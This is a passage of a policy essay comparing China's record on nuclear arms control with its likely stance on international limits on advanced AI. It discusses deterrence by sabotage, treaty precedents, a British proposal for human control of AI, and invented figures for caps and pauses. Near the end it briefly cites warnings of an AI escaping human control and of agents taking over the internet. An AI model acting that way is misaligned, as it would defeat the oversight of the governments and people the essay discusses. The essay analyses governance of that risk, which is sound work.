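The best-known proposal to treat advanced AI like nuclear weapons is an American paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs a research group on AI safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded a company that supplies training data. They expect that if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals will sabotage the project, perhaps by cyberattack or even by bombing its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

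*Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for non-proliferation, aimed at "rogue actors" such as terrorists. China would therefore be one of the powers that deter each other, and would share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from everyone else. China could accept some of this, since its 2023 initiative also calls for joint work against the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups. The third part of the strategy is for states to strengthen their own economies and armed forces through AI, so the strategy does not require any major power to stop developing AI.

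The planning of 1963 and 1964 gives reasons to doubt that sabotage would work so reliably. American officials feared that an attack on China's nuclear plants would miss some of them, and they had misidentified one they did find. Large data centres are probably easier to find than secret reactors, but a trained model is a file that its owners can copy to another site before an attack. A state would also have to recognise a rival's bid for dominance in time. If it mistook an ordinary commercial project for such a bid, it could start a war needlessly.

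Other researchers doubt that the conditions for an AI version of the NPT exist yet. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. On this view, the major powers are unlikely to agree on AI until they share an idea of what "AI stability" means. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that mutual vulnerability already exists, but even if they are right, this vulnerability cannot restrain governments that do not yet believe in it.

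The same review describes a second criticism, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, of plans that rely on a "club" of advanced states. Such a club could divide the world into countries that control AI and countries that depend on them, much as critics say the NPT does with nuclear weapons. China has made a similar complaint about exclusive groups, although it would probably be offered a place in any club that was meant to work.

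*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT, with its IAEA inspectors, and the treaty that bans chemical weapons as the two strongest precedents for a binding agreement on AI. The paper argues that the NPT's legal promises and independent inspections work together. But the NPT requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. An agreement on the most advanced AI would have to cover the United States and China first, because developers build it there. The chemical weapons treaty is a better model in this respect because it imposes the same ban and inspections on every member. China ratified it in 1997, the year after it signed the CTBT.

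The review of nuclear analogies also covers Jeffrey Ding's work on a more modest precedent, the sharing of nuclear safety technology. He studies when the United States shared it with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and when it did not. One example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a weapon without authorisation. Governments could share an equivalent for AI without agreeing on who may build what. That would avoid most of the disputes over rank, but it would make AI safer only if the other side installed it.

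### Four conditions from the nuclear record

China's record suggests that four things made a limit easier for it to accept: already having the capability, helping to draft the text, having equal rank in it, and not being locked into a position behind other states. None of these was necessary in every case, so they are more useful for anticipating China's likely objections than as requirements that a proposal must meet.

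China had no tested weapon when it rejected the PTBT in 1963, but it is already one of the leading AI powers. Castillo and Chan report that Chinese models are often cheaper to use than advanced American ones and by some measures just as capable. Outsiders cannot compare unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger than it looks. Even so, if a limit on AI were adopted now, China's position would be closer to the one it held when it signed the CTBT in 1996 than to the one it held in 1963.

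A country with a few hundred warheads that can survive an attack can deter one with thousands, which let China stop testing while it was far behind. Nobody knows whether any level of AI would similarly be enough for a country that is behind. If the most advanced system would let its owner defeat every other country's defences, second place would be worth little, and neither government could safely settle for it. China also depends on foreign chips for part of its AI capability, and it will be slow to regard that capability as secure while another government can cut off the supply.

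China helped write the CTBT and signed it on the day it opened for signature. The governance initiative, the letter to the UN and the organisation in Shanghai all suggest that China also wants to help write any rules on AI. It would probably be a demanding negotiator. In Geneva it used the negotiations to make inspections harder to order and to insist on a list of states that must ratify, which still keeps the treaty from taking effect. Including China in the drafting of an AI agreement makes its signature more likely but may also weaken the agreement.

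The newest invitation comes from Britain. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an urgent international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants to conclude a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain will preside over the G20, a group of large economies that includes China. He proposed four guardrails:

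- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

China could accept most of the British proposal without changing its policy. Xi had already endorsed Burnham's central principle in Shanghai in July and again in Shenzhen. The guardrails apply equally to every country and set no limit that would keep a country that is behind from catching up. The third part would be the hardest for China to accept, because it has long treated openness about its weapons as a danger to the weaker side and may regard its most advanced AI in the same way. Drafting has also begun without China. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before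 the next G20 meeting, and Burnham consulted the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind but, by his office's account, no Chinese company. The proposal may still meet more resistance in Washington than in Beijing, given what Trump said in Shenzhen.

**Equal rank in the text.** Taken literally, China's 2023 demand for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries" would rule out any AI treaty with two classes of member, even one that put China in the upper class. The nuclear case suggests a less literal reading, since China denounced the NPT's two classes for more than 20 years and then joined the upper one. But it joined only after most developing countries had accepted the treaty. China has now brought a group of mostly developing countries into its Shanghai organisation, and it could hardly accept a privilege in AI that those countries still called unjust.

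Chen Xueyin objected to a test ban in 1993 because it would preserve China's lag, and the Global Times commentary makes the same objection about AI. Yet China signed the CTBT, which did preserve an enormous American lead. It seems to have done so because it could finish a last series of tests first and its leaders thought the resulting force sufficient. How much a country that is behind would lose from a freeze on AI depends on how the freeze works.

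### A leader and a follower

Suppose a leading country has trained its largest model with 100 units of computing power, a follower with 50 and a third country with 5. Each doubles its largest training run every year, so the follower is always one year behind the leader. These numbers are invented and ignore differences in skill. The table gives each country's largest run after two years under several arrangements. Under the licence, countries that have passed a threshold by a cut-off date may continue without limit, while all others must stay at or below 10 units. During the pause, no country may exceed its largest run so far. Chip controls, where they apply, limit the follower to 60 units.

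| Arrangement | Leader | Follower | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 400 | 200 | 20 |
| No agreement, chip controls on the follower | 400 | 60 | 20 |
| Cap at the leader's level of 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| The same cap, chip controls on the follower | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Licence for countries already above 75 | 400 | 10 | 10 |
| Licence for countries already above 40 | 400 | 200 | 10 |
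| Equal pause for two years | 100 | 50 | 5 |

The leader gives up the most under the cap. It forgoes 300 units of growth and loses its whole lead within a year, when the follower reaches 100. A leader would offer this only if it feared the technology more than it feared the follower. If the leader keeps its chip controls, the follower is allowed to train at 100 but can reach only 60. That is still far better for the follower than controls without a cap, which would leave it facing a rival at 400. The follower might refuse anyway, because its consent is the one thing it can trade for an end to the controls.

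The nuclear record is also a reason not to assume that China would accept a cap on AI just because it left room to grow. New START's ceiling would have let China more than double its arsenal, but China showed no interest in joining. A cap also needs inspectors, whom a secretive government may not want to admit.

The effect of the licence depends on the threshold. If negotiators set it at 75, the follower has to give up a model it has already built while the leader gives up nothing, which is how India has always seen the NPT. If they set it at 40, the leader and the follower both carry on as before and only the third country has to give anything up, which is roughly how the NPT treated China. Washington and Beijing would find the threshold of 40 easiest to agree on, but it would not limit the most powerful systems, because it would restrict only the countries that do not have them.

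The equal pause resembles the CTBT. The leader forgoes 300 units and the follower 150, and the follower ends with half as much as the leader, just as it would have without the pause. A pause harms the follower's relative position only if the follower had been catching up. If it were tripling its runs every year instead of doubling them, it would reach 450 after two years and overtake the leader, and the pause would prevent that. If chip controls would have held it at 60 while the leader went on to 400, the pause would keep it from falling much further behind.

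Chip controls therefore make a pause more attractive to a follower, because they worsen its prospects without one, but they also make it harder for the follower to believe that the leader wants anything except to stay ahead. The second effect seems stronger in China's case so far, judging by the reaction to Amodei's essay.

The leader also has reason to distrust a pause on training, because it does not stop anyone from building chip factories. A follower could spend the two years preparing and then grow much faster than before. According to the Global Times commentator, Amodei wanted the controls to stop China from using an American slowdown to overtake the United States. Each side could therefore see the same pause as a trap, and they might need to negotiate about chips and training together.

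A badly drafted pause could also repeat the inequality of the 1963 test ban. If an agreement barred large new training runs but let companies keep improving their existing models, the leader would have the better model to improve. The PTBT had a similar effect because it allowed underground tests.

### Where the comparison fails

The NPT could divide its members by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before its cut-off date. AI has no comparable event, because models improve gradually and researchers disagree about which abilities matter. Negotiators could use computing power as a threshold, as in the example, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold would soon correspond to a different level of ability. Distillation, which has no close nuclear equivalent, blurs the line further, because customers who buy access to American companies'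 models can use the answers to train rival models.

AI is also a large industry in China, where core AI businesses produced more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) of output in 2025, according to Xinhua. Giving up nuclear tests cost the Chinese economy nothing, and Zou Yunhua listed economic development among China's reasons for accepting the CTBT. With AI, that same priority is a reason to resist limits. A limit on only the largest training runs would not affect most commercial uses, but companies earn money from having the best model, so they would still lose some income.

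Private companies build most AI. In 1996 China's leaders could end nuclear testing by overruling one army and a few laboratories, but the country now has more than 6,200 AI companies. The Chinese government has great power over them, but it also had great power over the state company that sold ring magnets to Pakistan, and its leaders may not have known about the sale. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and no government can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. In the United States, the heads of three leading AI companies asked for a slowdown but the president was unenthusiastic, a split with no parallel in nuclear testing.

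Limits on AI would be harder to verify as well. A nuclear explosion of any size shakes the ground, though the dispute over Lop Nur shows that seismic data may not be enough to identify the cause of a very small tremor. A training run produces no such signal. Inspectors could look for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity, and count the chips inside, but they would also have to establish what the chips were doing, because the same machines can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. A company can also rent computing power in another country, which is why Amodei wanted action on remote access. Checking an AI agreement might require routine access to working sites, and in the CTBT talks China fought hard over the rules for even occasional inspections.

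Some differences favour an agreement. Nuclear weapons mainly threaten the countries they are aimed at, but an AI system that escaped human control could harm the country that built it. China would then have a reason, independent of its rank or American goodwill, to accept limits. The closest equivalent in 1963 was fallout, which Zhou Enlai's letter to the world's governments did not mention. Chinese leaders now mention losing control of AI in almost every major statement on the subject, but they have not yet shown what they would give up to prevent it.

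The gap between the two countries in AI also seems small by nuclear standards. By 1996 the United States had conducted more than 20 times as many nuclear tests as China, a difference China could not have made up in decades. A freeze puts the follower at much less of a disadvantage when the gap is narrow. But it may also be harder for both countries to accept, because the follower has a real hope of taking the lead and the leader fears that it will.

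The most serious difference is time. China joined the NPT more than 27 years after its first nuclear test. Amodei predicted in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down. Burnham warned in November of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. They may be wrong about the timing, but if they are even roughly right, a policy change that took as long as China's would come much too late.

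China may accept limits on AI sooner than it accepted limits on nuclear weapons. Its Foreign Ministry had about five disarmament officials in 1982, whereas in 2026 Chinese authorities were publishing the third version of a national framework on AI safety. China also now has a UN seat, and it has not spent two decades calling international rules on AI a conspiracy, so its leaders could sign an agreement without disowning their predecessors. That advantage could shrink, because each time Chinese officials and newspapers describe an American safety proposal as an attempt at monopoly, they make it a little more awkward to accept the next one.
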